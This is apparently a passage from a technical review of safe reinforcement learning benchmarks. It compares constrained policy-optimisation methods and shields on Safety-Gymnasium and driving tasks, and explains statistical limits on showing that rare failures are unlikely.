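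P3O ranked first most often but exceeded the budget in 7 of the 24 settings. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in only one but seldom earned a high reward. The choice between them depends on how bad it is to exceed the budget, which the benchmark does not measure. CPO was not among the eight algorithms tested.

Counting wins also hides how close the results were. A method with an average cost of 25.1 cannot win a setting, and a win by 1% counts as much as a win by 50%.

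The ranking also depends on tuning. On the task of pushing a block to a goal, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping constant ε, which has nothing to do with safety, from 0.3 to 0.1. This change alone raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Cost was less sensitive to tuning, and stayed close to the budget under most settings for PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS.

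Avoiding hazards sometimes lowers performance only slightly. In one recorded episode of the easiest goal task, a robot trained with CRPO steered around most hazards and reached 31 goals, while a robot that ignored safety drove through them and reached 33. Camera images make learning much harder. When the policies received 64-by-64-pixel images instead of sensor readings, no algorithm that Tomilin and colleagues tried, including plain PPO, learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks.

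### Setting the budget to zero

A budget of 25 allows some violations. Wagner and colleagues instead set the budget to zero and compared SB-TRPO with ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. A zero budget is difficult for Lagrangian methods because cost is never negative, so λ can only rise and the result depends heavily on its initial value.

The benchmark results include two measures. The safety probability is the share of episodes without any violation. The safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

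None of the ten existing methods combined a positive safe reward with a safety probability of at least 50% on all seven tasks. P3O came closest, with six. All ten managed it when a simulated car drove in a circle and when a one-legged robot hopped under a speed limit, and five managed it with a swimming robot. On the other four tasks, in which a robot must reach a goal or push a box to one, the number was between one and three. The hardest by this measure was Point Goal, where the Point robot drives to goals among many hazards:

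| Method | Safe reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 2.2 | 34% |
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO, a variant of CPO | −2.2 | 88% |

CPO's policies were safer than most, but they earned less reward than a robot that stands still, which earns about zero. The recovery steps probably explain this. In the circle task, Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the direction that would raise reward fastest. The angle was mostly between 60 and 70 degrees for SB-TRPO but around 90 degrees or more for CPO and C-TRPO, so the updates of those two methods did little or nothing to raise reward.

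SB-TRPO met both criteria on every task, but it had a violation in about a third of Point Goal episodes. Its average cost on that task was 18, so the policy would count as safe by the usual standard of 25. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining their method with safeguards during deployment.

The existing methods were also tested with a budget of 15. On the easier tasks, their policies used up this budget and became much less safe, with hardly any gain in reward.

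### The price of a shield

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a second policy purely for safety and uses it as a backup. At step t, the task policy may act only if the backup policy could take over afterwards with an accident risk below εₜ. The paper proves that, in a finite MDP, the total risk stays within a limit ε if the thresholds εₜ sum to at most ε. When the transition probabilities were known, measured safety on four small finite test problems was consistent with this limit, up to sampling error.

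The experiments on continuous tasks use DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict the consequences of actions from camera images. Before each action, the shield estimates the risk from 512 simulated runs of 30 steps. The table gives results, averaged over five seeds, on two Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal1 and PointGoal2. PointGoal2 has more obstacles.

| Method | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: violation rate | PointGoal2: return | PointGoal2: violation rate |
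|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without constraints | 22.2 | 0.056 | 20.6 | 0.188 |
| DreamerV3 with a Lagrange multiplier | 19.1 | 0.011 | 12.7 | 0.034 |
| AMBS, an earlier shield | 16.7 | 0.004 | 6.4 | 0.013 |
| RECREG | 17.3 | 0.005 | 7.9 | 0.021 |

The sizes of these rates suggest that they count unsafe steps rather than unsafe episodes. If so, RECREG reduced unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode from 56 to 5 on PointGoal1 and from 188 to 21 on PointGoal2. These reductions are proportionally similar, but RECREG lowered the return by 22% on PointGoal1 and by 62% on PointGoal2. The comparison with AMBS is inconclusive. On PointGoal2, the standard errors are 0.018 for RECREG and 0.009 for AMBS, both larger than the difference between the two rates.

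The theorem gives no guarantee for these runs, even if the learned model is perfect. Goodall and Belardinelli set εₜ to 0.01 at every step, so the thresholds add up to 10 over 1,000 steps, while a probability cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge that treating the threshold as a free setting loses the guarantee.

### When a gain disappears

Training the same algorithm with a different seed can give a very different policy. In CRAX, the 95% confidence interval on the hardest tasks extended about 30% above and below the mean even with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

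Tetteh and Fleming's study illustrates how this affects a comparison. They added a reward bonus to PPO-Lagrangian that was larger when the camera image matched descriptions of safe driving. They computed the bonus with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text description. They tested the method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and on a Bullet Safety-Gym task in which a car must reach a goal among obstacles. They call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds four times the budget.

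| Environment | Runs per method | Catastrophes, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophes, with CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, light traffic | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive, medium traffic | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive, heavy traffic | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet Safety-Gym | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

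Tests in heavy traffic alone would have shown a large improvement, but even that result is uncertain. When Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same settings, the catastrophe rate in heavy traffic was 27.6%, compared with 19.4% for the first set. Part of the gain may also come from cars that hardly drove. In heavy traffic, 29% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and a very low return, versus 5% without it.

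On Bullet Safety-Gym, CLIP lowered the cost during training but showed no clear benefit in testing. After two million steps, the average training cost was 25.6 with CLIP and 43.0 without it. In 200 test episodes per run, the catastrophe rate was 11.3% with CLIP and 12.5% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The robot draws its actions at random during training but uses the mean action in tests, so the training curve describes a different policy from the one tested.

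PPO-Lagrangian had an even larger gap between training and test costs on MetaDrive. In heavy traffic, its average cost was 41 at the end of training and 150 in the tests, with a budget of 25. Traffic was random in training but fixed in the tests. The same algorithm stayed within budget in 23 of CRAX's 24 settings, so a good record on one suite is weak evidence of how an algorithm will do on another. Ramanujam and colleagues likewise found that existing algorithms could handle some of the planning problems in SafeOR-Gym but had fundamental difficulties with others.

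The choice of baseline can reverse a result. On a simulated racetrack, the method with CLIP had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. PPO-Lagrangian had a rate of 2.5% with the same training settings and 18.3% with different ones, so CLIP looks harmful in the first comparison and helpful in the second. Neither comparison is strong evidence about safe driving, because none of the policies completed even the first of the track's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance driven, and the cars with low costs had mostly stayed still.

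Small numbers of runs also limit what a statistical test can show. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even the clearest possible result, in which every run of a given method beats every run of the other, would happen by chance one time in 20 if the methods did not differ. With five runs per method, the figure is one in 252.

### Zero violations in 200 episodes

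With enough runs and equal tuning, a benchmark can establish that one method does better than another on its tasks. For example, RECREG reduces violations on PointGoal1 by about 20 times the standard error of either rate. Bounding the probability of a rare failure with a benchmark is much harder.

Suppose a policy has a violation in a fraction p of episodes, independently of one another. The probability that n test episodes contain no violation is (1−p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this is still at least 5% satisfies

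(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 200 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, according to the statistical rule of three. At that rate, a fleet of robots that together run 1,000 episodes a day would have about 15 unsafe episodes a day.

It takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation to show that the violation rate is below one in 10,000, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. If an episode has 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, a single physical robot would need 17 days for the first test and almost five years for the second. At CRAX's top speed of about a million steps per second, the same tests take half a minute and 50 minutes in simulation. However, the bound applies only to the simulator, so the true rate on a more slippery floor can be higher.

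The rule also assumes that the engineer chose the policy before the test. Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies for 200 episodes each and keeps one with no violations. If every policy has a true violation rate of 1.5%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will show no violations. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes avoids this problem.

The sample size for a claim about a training method is the number of training runs, because all the test episodes from one run share the same policy. SOOPER was trained five times on the race car, so its sample size there was five.

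The same arithmetic limits shields that estimate risk by simulation. With the same threshold at every step, RECREG would need εₜ = 0.00001 to keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1%. If none of its 512 simulated runs ends in an accident, the risk of the action could still be about 0.6%, or 600 times the threshold. Confirming that the risk is below the threshold with the same confidence would take about 300,000 simulated runs before every action.
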